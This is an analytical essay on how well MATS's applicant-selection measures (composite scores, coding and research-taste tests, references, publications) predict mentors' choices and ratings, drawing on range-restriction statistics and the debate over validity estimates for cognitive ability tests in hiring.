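Test scores predict moderately well which applicants mentors choose. Only the coding test has been compared with mentors' ratings of participants across several cohorts, and it has not predicted those ratings at all. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or rely on it less. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because mentors have rated only the applicants who were admitted.

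### The composite score

The composite score largely decides which applicants on the Empirical track reach the mentors. With its weights multiplied out, it is:

composite = 0.50 × *m* × research skills + 0.175 × machine-learning engineering + 0.105 × software engineering + 0.07 × mathematics + 0.15 × soft skills

The relevance multiplier *m* is 1 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. The composite runs from 0 to 4. A physicist who scores 3 for research skills in a distant field gets 0.9 points for those skills, while someone with the same score from AI safety work gets 1.5.

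MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the composite an AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.86) for predicting which of 1,683 applicants at least one stream would rank. Streams ranked 147 of them. The AUC partly reflects MATS's own use of the composite to decide which applicants the mentors saw. Of the 1,683 applicants, 892 never reached the last stage, and no stream ranked any of them.

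A lottery would have done almost as well. Suppose MATS had given every applicant a random number and sent the 791 highest to the mentors, who then ranked 147 without regard to the numbers. Each ranked applicant would have a higher number than all 892 rejected ones, and would beat the other 644 in the last stage half the time:

AUC = (892 + 0.5 × 644) / 1,536 ≈ 0.79

MATS let some low scorers through by other routes, so the benchmark for its actual process should be somewhat lower. Still, most of the 0.82 is due to the gate, as MATS points out. Among the 791 applicants who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.68 (0.63 to 0.72). That figure could be too low or too high. The gate had already removed many low scorers, which makes the composite look weaker than it is, but mentors who could see the score may have followed it, which would make the composite look stronger.

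MATS also overstates how well the composite identifies applicants who have almost no chance of being ranked. *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of the last stage because mentors almost never rank them. But in its table, streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of applicants in each of the four lowest tenths of the pool. A cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed about a quarter of the ranked applicants in the table (33 of 130). Some of them may have arrived by special routes, but mentors still wanted them.

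The exact weights in the composite matter little. MATS chose them by judgement, and its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares them with weights fitted to mentors' choices among 480 applicants. The fitted weights had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.674 for the current weights and 0.675 for equal weights on all five components. Even that small advantage is overstated, because MATS tested the fitted weights on the same applicants it used to fit them. The fitted weight for machine-learning engineering, the composite's largest technical component, was zero.

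None of this shows that machine-learning engineering is useless to a safety researcher, because the outcome measured is still whether a mentor chose the applicant. Mentors and the language model that scores applications read much of the same material. If both give higher ratings to applicants from famous universities, they will agree about such an applicant whether or not the university made her a better researcher. Their agreement is therefore closer to evidence of reliability than of predictive validity.

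The composite's results also conflicted with the judgment of a selector who had more evidence about the applicants. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection process, and according to MATS his application includes a work test of about 12 hours of research. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of his trainees in the summer 2026 applications. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed the composite stage (56%) and eight of the 14 who failed it (57%), which are practically the same rate.

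Twelve hours of research may reveal something that a CV doesn't. But Nanda's process may account for many of these rankings, in which case he was choosing his trainees again. Without mentor ratings for the summer 2026 fellows, there was no way to tell whether Nanda's judgment or the composite was more accurate.

### The research-taste test

In the research-taste test, applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. Streams could choose whether to use the test, and about half of the applicants in the last stage took it. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted whether streams ranked an applicant with an AUC of 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69), based on 393 people. Streams ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The AUC would probably be a little higher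 without the 24 people MATS flagged for cheating, who scored well but were rarely ranked.

The composite had nearly the same AUC among these people (0.62), yet the two scores had almost nothing to do with each other. Their correlation was 0.03, even though half of the composite is supposed to reflect research skills. One possibility is that the taste test is mostly noise. That seems unlikely, because MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* found a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts. If the parts are equally good, the whole test has a reliability of about 0.78:

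2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64) ≈ 0.78

The test measures something fairly consistently, though a marker who liked the first part might also have been generous with the second. The test could be measuring research taste or skill at writing persuasive answers to open questions.

Two useful, unrelated measures should work better together than either does alone. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the taste score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, a gain of 0.045 (interval −0.005 to 0.095). One would hope for a gain of this size from a second modest test, but the true gain could be zero.

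MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five scores were above the median for each applicant: the composite, the coding test, the taste test and two measures of engagement with AI safety. Streams ranked 16 of the 24 applicants who were above the median on all five, and 8 of the 91 who were above it on none. But the count predicted ranking no better than the composite alone, with an AUC of 0.68 for both.

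The count also depends partly on whether an applicant took the taste test, since anyone who hadn't could reach at most four. Streams ranked 26% of the people who took the test and 11% of those who didn't. The people who took it already had higher composites and had applied to different streams.

All of these figures measure whether applicants were chosen, and the mentors who asked for the taste test presumably read the results. Nobody can yet compare the test's scores with mentor ratings.

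### An engineering task from outside MATS

One comparison uses a test score instead of mentors' opinions. Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected applicants to their joint summer 2026 stream a five-hour take-home task in research engineering, which they designed independently of MATS's rubric. Eighty-seven people completed it. The correlations below come from MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*.

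| Score | Correlation with task score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Coding test | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.36 |
| Software engineering | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.36 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Mathematics | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.05 |
| Soft skills | −0.09 | −0.29 to 0.12 |

The result for the composite is less damning than it looks, because soft skills and research record make up 65% of it and there is little reason to expect either to matter much in a coding exercise. The result for machine-learning engineering is more troubling, because that score is supposed to reflect much the same ability as the task. MATS could predict very little about an applicant's performance on the five-hour engineering task from a language model's assessment of their engineering experience.

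However, the 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection, which may explain the negative correlation for mathematics. Applicants with weak engineering needed some other strength to reach the take-home task, and that strength may have been mathematics. Good mathematicians would then tend to be weaker engineers among those who reached the task, even if the two abilities were unrelated among applicants in general. With 87 people, the negative correlation could also be due to chance. The same selection effect is also relevant to the coding test, for which MATS has more data.

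### The coding test and mentor ratings

In cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, MATS used the same commercial coding assessment, made by CodeSignal. The table gives MATS's figures for how well the assessment predicted admission and how strongly it correlated with mentors' later ratings.

| | Cohort 7.0 | Cohort 8.0 | Cohort 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for admission | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 95% interval for the AUC | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.82 |
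| Fellows with a test score and a rating | 57 | 70 | 71 |
| Correlation with overall rating | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| With domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| With research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| With AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| With mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 |

MATS calls the contrast between admission and later ratings the "CodeSignal paradox". In its summary of all the studies, MATS lists the paradox among its most robust findings and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

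Each of these correlations is too uncertain to rely on alone. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation with the overall rating of about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.06. Mentors' ratings are a weak measure of good work, but a coding test should predict their ratings of domain skill best, and the pooled correlation with those is only −0.03 (−0.18 to 0.12). Among people whom MATS admitted, the coding test predicted mentors' ratings very weakly at best.

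MATS describes the correlations with the separate ratings as small and inconsistent. That is a fair description of three of them, but the correlation with mission alignment is negative in all three cohorts and about −0.25 when pooled, with an interval from −0.38 to −0.11. Learning to program is unlikely to make people care less about AI safety. Strong programmers may have other reasons for applying, such as wanting a route to a well-paid job. Alternatively, selectors may have accepted less commitment from excellent programmers and less programming skill from very committed people, which would create a negative correlation among fellows even if there were none among applicants.

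### All the application features together

Because a combination of measures can predict performance even when a single test does not, MATS used regression to predict mentor ratings from everything it had recorded about fellows at the application stage. For cohort 7.0, the predictors were the coding score, level of education, and counts of the skills an applicant was familiar with, had applied or was expert in. For the next two cohorts, MATS added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

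The features accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, although MATS puts the maximum at about 25%.

All three figures are too high, because a regression always finds some pattern in the people it is fitted to. If someone replaced the predictors with random numbers, they would on average still account for *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variation, where *p* is the number of predictors and *n* the number of people. A standard adjustment for this is

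adjusted share = 1 − (1 − *R*²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *p* − 1)

where *R*² is the share that the regression reports.

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | Share explained | Expected from random numbers | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In cohort 7.0, the application predicted no better than random numbers. It did clearly better than chance in cohort 8.0. In cohort 9.0, random numbers would do as well or better about one time in ten. All three adjusted shares are below 25%, so MATS's summary is reasonable, though not for the reason MATS gives. Predictions for new applicants would be even less accurate, because MATS would have to use weights fitted to earlier applicants.

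The same problem undermines a more encouraging result. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75 for predicting which fellows from four cohorts would publish, and describes them as a moderate but probably optimistic signal. An ordinary regression on the same number of random predictors would produce AUCs of roughly 0.71, 0.78, 0.90 and 0.75 in cohorts of these sizes (21 to 87 people), so the reported AUCs are no evidence that anything on the application predicts publishing.

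MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that reviewers' scores correlated more strongly with mentor ratings than a language model's counts of each applicant's skills did. The four human scores accounted for 16% of the variation in mentor ratings in cohort 8.0 (86 fellows) and 18% in cohort 9.0 (59 fellows). After adjustment, both figures are about 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. The counts accounted for 5% and 6%, or about 1% after adjustment. MATS cautions that the counts are a crude version of its current rubric, so this doesn't show that people read applications better than language models do.

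It does show that mentor ratings are partly predictable, even among fellows. The coding test's failure therefore can't be explained by pure noise in the ratings, or by admission making every measure look useless.

### How admission can hide a useful test

Admission could still have hidden the value of the coding test in particular. Suppose that coding and research skill are unrelated among applicants, and that a fellowship adds the two scores and admits the top 7%. MATS accepted about that share in summer 2025, counting only applicants who completed every stage, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Suppose also that each skill correlates 0.50 with performance among all applicants. Together, the two skills then account for half of the variation in performance.

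Everyone admitted has a high total score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the variance of the total among fellows is only 15.2% of what it was among applicants. Admission doesn't change how much the difference between the two scores varies, though, so fellows still range from brilliant programmers with ordinary research skill to brilliant researchers with ordinary programming skill. A fellow who is an exceptional programmer is therefore likely to be a weaker researcher than the other fellows. The correlation between the two skills is zero among applicants and −0.74 among fellows.

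Performance depends on the total, which now hardly varies. With coding and performance each scaled to have a variance of 1 among applicants, the figures among fellows are:

- variance of coding: (0.152 + 1) / 2 = 0.576
- variance of performance: 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 = 0.576
- covariance of the two (how far they vary together): 0.5 × 0.152 = 0.076
- correlation: 0.076 / 0.576 ≈ 0.13

The correlation has fallen from 0.50 to 0.13, although the test is just as good as before. If a study of 60 fellows observed a correlation of 0.13, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.37, so the result would be consistent with a useless test. The fellowship would need about 450 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

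If the fellowship gives coding more weight than it deserves, the correlation can even turn negative. *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) uses a similar model of two skills to explain a finding at Google. According to *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), a team there modeled employee performance in the mid-2000s and found that experience of programming competitions predicted worse performance. The data covered only people Google had hired, so it didn't justify the conclusion people drew, that competitions produce bad engineers. If Google's interviewers had been too impressed by competitions, they would have hired some winners who were weak in other ways.

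Peter Norvig, the Google research director who had made the finding famous, later said that the correlation disappeared when the company gathered more data. Range restriction had therefore been used to explain a correlation that probably didn't exist. Range restriction is real, but people can use it to excuse any test that fails, so it is worth checking whether the effect is large enough to explain a particular result.

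In MATS's case, the distortion from admission isn't large enough to hide a strong correlation. Coding would predict admission with an AUC of about 0.89 in the worked example, but the real figures were 0.70 to 0.78. Coding therefore counted for less in MATS's decisions, and admission should have distorted its correlation less. If coding's weight in the example is lowered to match the real AUCs, a correlation of 0.50 among applicants falls only to between 0.3 and 0.4 among fellows, or to about 0.2 if the ratings also had a reliability of only 0.5. The upper end of the pooled interval for the real data is 0.06, which is below even the 0.13 in the original example.

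Under the same assumptions, however, a modest test whose correlation with mentor ratings is 0.20 among applicants would show roughly none among fellows, which is compatible with what MATS observed. Such a test would pick the better of two random applicants about 56% of the time, which could still help to narrow down two thousand applications. The calculation assumes that the other qualities MATS selects for predict ratings well. If they predict ratings poorly, selection lowers the correlation less, and the coding test is more likely to be as weak among applicants as it looks among fellows.

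Medical training offers a similar case. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that none of the measures used to choose students for combined medical and research degrees predicted how they did in the program, even when they compared the top and bottom fifths. But the bottom fifth had also been good enough to get in, so the comparison still leaves out the applicants who were rejected.

In summer 2026, MATS ran something close to an experiment. It sent 14 applicants to the last stage who had missed the composite's cut-off but scored in the top 10% on the coding test. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the regular way. MATS concludes that advancing people on their coding scores added clear value, which seems to conflict with its advice to drop the test.

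However, the comparison is unfair because the 14 strong coders had an average composite of 2.55, slightly above the average for the whole last stage, while the group they beat averaged 0.06. Mentors might well have liked them without knowing their coding scores. Streams ranked five of the 14, compared with 19% of all last-stage applicants, which is a good result but could easily be luck. Being ranked is also another measure of being chosen, and too few of them became fellows for their ratings to be conclusive.

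MATS still tests applicants' coding. Its custom coding test in summer 2026 had an AUC of 0.61 (0.55 to 0.66) for predicting which applicants would be ranked in the last stage, and MATS lists a coding assessment of three to five hours for winter 2027. The ratings from the three earlier cohorts can't show whether these tests work better.

They also can't show how applicants who could barely program would have done, because few such people are likely to have become fellows. A research project may be impossible without a certain level of coding skill, but extra skill beyond that level may make little difference. A coding test could then screen out people who can't do the work but be useless for ranking the rest.

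## Intelligence and general hiring tests

MATS has no results yet for its new 20-minute reasoning test. But the test resembles tests of general mental ability, and psychologists have compared scores on those tests with job performance in hundreds of studies. For more than twenty years the accepted correlation was 0.51. The true figure may be less than half that, and researchers still disagree about it.

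### Why employers test intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or spatial puzzles. General mental ability is what these performances have in common. It includes reasoning, solving problems, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly, which is roughly what people mean by intelligence.

The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported the figure of 0.51 in a 1998 summary of 85 years of hiring research. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, had a higher correlation than ability tests, at 0.54. Structured interviews, which put the same questions to everyone and score the answers by fixed rules, tied with ability tests at 0.51.

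Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that Schmidt and Hunter had other reasons for putting ability first. An employer can buy an ability test ready-made and give it to applicants for almost any job, including people who have never done the work. Schmidt and Hunter also had an explanation for why the tests worked, which was that people with more ability learn a job faster and end up knowing more about it.

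### The disputed correction

Schmidt and Hunter took their figure from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests run by the US Employment Service. In most of these studies, people already working in a job took the tests and their supervisors rated them. Hunter reached 0.51 in three steps:

- The average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings, in jobs of medium complexity, was 0.28.
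- Hunter assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60. Correcting for this gave 0.28 / √0.60 ≈ 0.36.
- The workers in a typical study varied less in ability than the whole workforce did, with a standard deviation only 0.67 times as large. Correcting for this range restriction raised 0.36 to 0.51.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction for unreliable ratings but rejected the one for range restriction. When employers hire the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among those hired is 0.60 of the spread among all applicants. But the employers in these studies had hired without using the scores, perhaps by interview. Interviews could narrow the spread of ability only to the extent that interview performance correlated with ability.

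Let *r* be the correlation between ability and whatever the employer hired on, and let *u* be the spread that remains in the latter after hiring, as a fraction of the original. The remaining spread of ability is then

√(1 − *r*² × (1 − *u*²))

If an employer hires the top 30% of applicants on a method that correlates 0.5 with ability, *u* is about 0.51 for the method, but the spread of ability among those hired is still 0.90 of the spread among applicants. For that figure to fall to Hunter's 0.67, the method would have to correlate about 0.93 with ability if employers hired the top half of applicants, and about 0.80 even if they hired only the top 5%. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between ability tests and other hiring methods were about 0.50. In a later set of 264 studies of the same battery, the spread was 0.94, which requires hardly any correction.

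Reviews of other hiring methods had a similar problem. About 80% of the studies tested current employees, but reviewers took their figures for range restriction from the minority that tested applicants and applied them to every study. One European review of ability tests raised an average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62 by correcting for range restriction in this way and for unreliable ratings, although 78% of its studies tested current employees.

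Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction where they had no trustworthy figure for it, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate. The table below gives the results from their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column converts the revised average into the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants is also the better performer, assuming scores and performance both follow bell curves.

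| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised average | Exceeded in about 90% of settings | Higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |

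Conscientiousness is a personality trait that covers being organised, dependable and hard-working, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire.

The correlations vary widely between settings. Structured interviews have the highest average, 0.42, but the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. Some of that range probably reflects how well the interviews were designed. Kulikowski objects that "structured interview" is an umbrella term, and that a manager can't get a correlation of 0.42 just by putting random questions in a fixed order. There is also less evidence for interviews (105 studies and 7,864 people) than for ability tests (884 studies and 88,894 people).

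The methods at the top of the table mostly sample the job itself. This is encouraging for fellowships that set applicants a research task, but less so for those that rely on a coding test, which samples only part of a researcher's job. These methods also suit people who already have some of the skills, so they are less useful for choosing beginners.

The revision matters most for an employer who already uses several methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated how well the best combination of six methods, including interviews and integrity tests, predicts performance. Leaving out ability lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones.

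### The defence of ability tests

Kulikowski argues that employers select for ability even without a test. They ask for degrees and hold interviews that clever people tend to do well in. People also move towards jobs that suit their abilities. Workers in any one occupation would therefore vary less in ability than the population, whatever the formal hiring method. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) adds that an older review of clerical jobs found nearly the same uncorrected correlations in studies of applicants (0.23) and current employees (0.21). If hiring had narrowed the range of ability much more in one kind of study, the correlations should have differed.

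Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also identified conditions in which range restriction matters among current employees. In reply, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, accept that such conditions exist but maintain that they are uncommon. They endorse a correction wherever the necessary information is available. They estimate that the conditions arise only if an employer hires at most one applicant in ten, using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test.

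Part of this disagreement is about which population to describe. Selectors need to know how well a test works among their applicants, who have already sorted themselves by education and interest. Correcting to the whole workforce estimates how well it works in a different population. Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's correction for the battery's original purpose, which was to guide unemployed people towards jobs, but they accept that the correlation with supervisors' ratings may be lower when one employer chooses among its own applicants.

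That concession doesn't settle the matter, because in older data the spread of ability among applicants for a job was only about 10% smaller than in the workforce. If Hunter's 0.67 is right, allowing for that 10% would lower his estimate only to about 0.46. The dispute about the old studies therefore depends on whether the 0.67 is right, and Cucina and Hayes acknowledge that nobody has a solid explanation for that figure.

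Newer data have made the old figure less relevant. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after corrections for unreliable ratings and, in studies of applicants, for range restriction.

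Cucina and Hayes find a decline paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and ability is supposed to matter more in complex jobs. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) offer an explanation in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability. They attribute this to rising education, since employers who demand degrees have already screened for ability, which leaves smaller differences for a later test to detect. They also found that corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about 75% of cases.

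The argument has continued. In September 2025, six defenders of ability tests published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports using the tests in both hiring and university admissions.

### What supervisors don't see

Even if everyone agreed on the corrections, Cucina and Hayes would still doubt that supervisors' ratings measure performance well, because supervisors see only part of the work and may reward people for being pleasant colleagues. The US Army's Project A, a large study from the 1980s, compared several measures of the same soldiers' performance. After correction for range restriction, ability correlated 0.15 with a factor drawn from supervisors' and peers' ratings, and 0.63 with technical proficiency in the soldier's own job.

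The proficiency score included written tests of job knowledge, which correlate about 0.50 with ability, so part of the gap comes from comparing one written test with another. But a gap remains when the test is purely practical. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.49 between ability and hands-on tests, in which an observer watches someone carry out a task such as repairing a radio. In the same data, the correlation between ability and supervisors' ratings is 0.27. Neither figure includes a correction for range restriction.

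Sackett and colleagues reply that hands-on tests show what people can do when they try hard for a short time, whereas ratings reflect what they usually do, which depends more on effort. Cucina and Hayes doubt this, partly because personality predicted soldiers' proficiency scores at least as well as it predicted their ratings. If everyone had been trying equally hard on the tests, personality should have mattered less to their scores.

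This applies to AI safety fellowships because a mentor's rating resembles a supervisor's. The reasoning test might fail to predict mentor ratings and still predict whose experiments are correct.

### From ordinary jobs to research

Hardly any of the older evidence comes from jobs that resemble research. Cucina and Hayes found that most of the jobs in the Employment Service studies were entry-level and that only 4% of the studies covered jobs requiring a degree. Extending the results to AI safety research means guessing, and there are reasons to guess in both directions.

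Ability may matter more in research. Defenders of the tests report higher correlations with performance in more complex jobs. Ability also predicts learning especially well, and people who enter a new field have a great deal to learn. In ten US Navy training schools, the corrected correlation between ability and course grades was about 0.55, though grades may favour people who are good at tests.

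However, applicants for research posts have usually passed through years of academic selection, so they probably vary much less in ability than other applicants do. Suppose the spread in a fellowship's pool is half of that in the pools behind the revised figure of 0.31. The expected correlation is then

(0.5 × 0.31) / √(1 − 0.31² + 0.5² × 0.31²) ≈ 0.16

If test scores correlate with performance at 0.16, then of two random applicants, the one who scores higher will perform better about 55% of the time. If MATS admitted the top 126 of 2,203 applicants on such a test alone, the average fellow would perform at about the 63rd percentile of applicants, which is a decent result for a test that takes twenty minutes.

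Differences in ability matter even among very able people. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions*, a 2010 review, calls it a persistent myth that scores stop mattering above some threshold. The best-known evidence against a threshold comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971. Children of about 12 or 13 took the mathematics section of the SAT, an exam for university applicants, and researchers followed the high scorers for decades. Among children in the top 1% for their age, those in the top quarter of that group were considerably more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate in science or engineering, publish research in those fields or hold a patent.

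The study could detect these differences because the exam was far too hard for most children of that age. A reasoning test on which most MATS applicants did well could not detect similar differences among them. The results also don't show that ability alone caused these differences, since a high score at 13 may lead to better teaching and more encouragement. And patents and papers measure how much research someone produces, not whether it makes AI safer.

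Still, a modest correlation can matter a lot if a few people produce most of the valuable work. Suppose ability correlates 0.3 with research output and both follow a bell curve. Someone of average ability then has a 0.7% chance of being in the top 1% for output, compared with 4.4% for someone at the 99th percentile of ability and 7.1% for someone at the 99.9th. The most able applicants are much more likely than average ones to reach the top 1%, but more than nine in ten of them won't.

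### Can intelligence stand in for good intentions?

A funder who has a reliable test of ability but no test of character might hope to use the ability test for both. The argument is that very intelligent people will see for themselves why AI safety matters and have less need to cheat. If so, ability and good character should be strongly correlated.

Suppose that ability and honesty correlate at 0.1. People in the top 1% for ability average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in ability, so on honesty they average

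0.1 × 2.67 ≈ 0.27

standard deviations above the mean. A typical member of this group is more honest than about 60% of people. About 39% of the group are less honest than average, compared with 50% of everyone, and about 6% are in the least honest tenth of the population. A funder who backed only the top 1% for ability would therefore still meet more than half as many very dishonest people as one who chose at random.

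Actual correlations between ability and personality are about this size or smaller. Sackett and colleagues cite a review in which the average was around 0.10. Ozkum's *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* reproduces a 2024 table by Foster and colleagues in which ability correlates 0.02 with conscientiousness and 0.00 with agreeableness, the tendency to be considerate and cooperative. The largest correlation between ability and a personality trait in the table is 0.19, for openness to experience, which is closer to curiosity than to goodness. With a correlation of 0.02, about 48% of the top 1% in ability would be below average in conscientiousness, so brilliant people would be hardly more likely than anyone else to be dependable.

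A conscientious person can be a careful liar, and an agreeable one may keep quiet about a colleague's fraud, so none of these traits is the same as honesty. The scores also come mostly from questionnaires, which people can answer to their own advantage. The true correlation between ability and honesty could therefore be higher than these figures, but it would have to be much higher to be useful. Even if the correlation were 0.5, about one in fifteen people in the top 1% of ability would be less honest than the average person.

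Ability also affects how much damage a dishonest person can do. The researcher who hid the bug in her code did work good enough to persuade a government to act. A less able researcher might also have hidden the bug, but a colleague would have been more likely to find it.

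## Credentials, track records and the judgement of senior researchers

Selectors who can't test ability or honesty directly can still look at an applicant's references and publications, and ask an experienced researcher for an opinion of the applicant. These sources provide some information, but they favour people already in the field, and there is less evidence that they predict good work than that they help people get chosen.

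### References and degrees

Applicants to MATS could name up to two referees, whom a language model sorted by employer. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often streams ranked applicants with each kind of referee in summer 2026. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of 86 fellows by kind of referee in cohort 9.0, the only cohort with data on both referees and ratings.

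| Referee's employer | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without | Mentor rating, with | Mentor rating, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| University, other science or engineering | 9.7% | 8.3% | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | 7.19 | 7.52 |

Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were much more likely to be selected. Some of the gap comes from 412 applicants with no classified referee, many of whom left the process before naming one. Streams ranked only three of the 412. Excluding them, the rates are 19.6% for applicants with such a referee and 8.9% for those without. Among Empirical applicants in the last stage, those who were ranked were only about 14 percentage points more likely than the others to have such a referee (an AUC of 0.57).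 Mentors could read the references before ranking anyone, so a familiar name may have swayed them.

The link to mentor ratings is weaker still. Mentors rated fellows with a safety referee 0.33 points higher, but the margin of error is about half a point either way, so the difference could easily be chance. That margin is based on a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points, which is implied by mentors giving about a quarter to a third of fellows an 8 or more. Fellows with a referee in academic machine learning were rated 0.49 points lower, which is at the edge of what chance would produce. MATS made seven such comparisons, so one difference of this size is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

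MATS also checked whether knowing about a safety referee helped predict mentor ratings beyond the scores reviewers had already given each application. Among 59 fellows, this information did not improve the predictions at all. One of the reviewers' scores was for motivation to work on AI safety, so the referee probably told MATS little that it didn't already know.

All of these figures concern where the referee works, but what the referee wrote may be more useful. In economics, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, found that a score built from referees' ratings and features of their letters mattered more for PhD admission than a standard entrance exam did. That result, too, concerns selection rather than later performance. Hall et al. (2017) tracked the later publications of biomedical PhD students at one American university.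 Letter writers had given higher ratings to students who went on to publish several first-author papers than to those who published none, while exam scores and grades did not distinguish the two groups. Professors' praise may therefore be more informative than the hiring managers MATS interviewed believe, at least when referees have to compare students on a scale on a form.

Most applicants have no referee whom a safety organisation would recognise. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants to MATS had a referee at an AI safety organisation. For *Bottlenecks and solutions for the x-risk ecosystem*, Berthet and Bramford interviewed more than 20 people involved in reducing risks to humanity's survival. They concluded that funding and hiring depend heavily on a network of trust, which favours people who have been around longer and systematically overlooks some talented newcomers.

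MATS has described its process as a "chain of trust", in which advisors choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. This lets MATS support research that its staff can't judge. But if the advisors have a mistaken idea of good research, they will tend to choose mentors who share it. The mentors' approval of a fellow is then weak evidence that the advisors were right.

Degrees are easier to get without connections, but their value depends on the job. Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that newcomers undervalue PhDs, whose open-ended research is good preparation for leading a project. But he doesn't think a PhD is the best preparation for most roles. Someone who wants to be a strong contributor to experiments would learn faster as an engineer on a good team. An employer who required a PhD for every post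 would therefore reject many suitable engineers.

A fellowship is also a credential. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that 123 surveyed alumni most often credited the program with connections and a stronger CV, ahead of any direct gain in skill. Alumni chose whether to answer, so the sample leans towards those who did well. If the alumni are right, though, admission itself improves a person's later career, so selectors who judge their past choices by later careers will overestimate how good those choices were.

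### What a publication record predicts

MATS recommends that reviewers keep scoring applicants' publication records, which it calls its most consistent signal. Its summary says the score predicts both mentor ratings and later publications, but the underlying studies offer weaker support. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS's study of mentor ratings, had publication scores for only two of its three cohorts and found no consistently strong predictor across all three. It singles out research independence as looking meaningful.

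MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that the publication score contributed more to models of later publications than any other feature, in both cohorts that had a score. This is weak evidence, because those models did no better than random numbers would have. The result is still plausible, because people who have finished one paper know how to finish another.

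The fellows also had very different amounts of time to publish. In cohort 6.0, 26 of 42 fellows had published something after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0 after about six months. Anyone who publishes within six months may have joined a project that was already well advanced.

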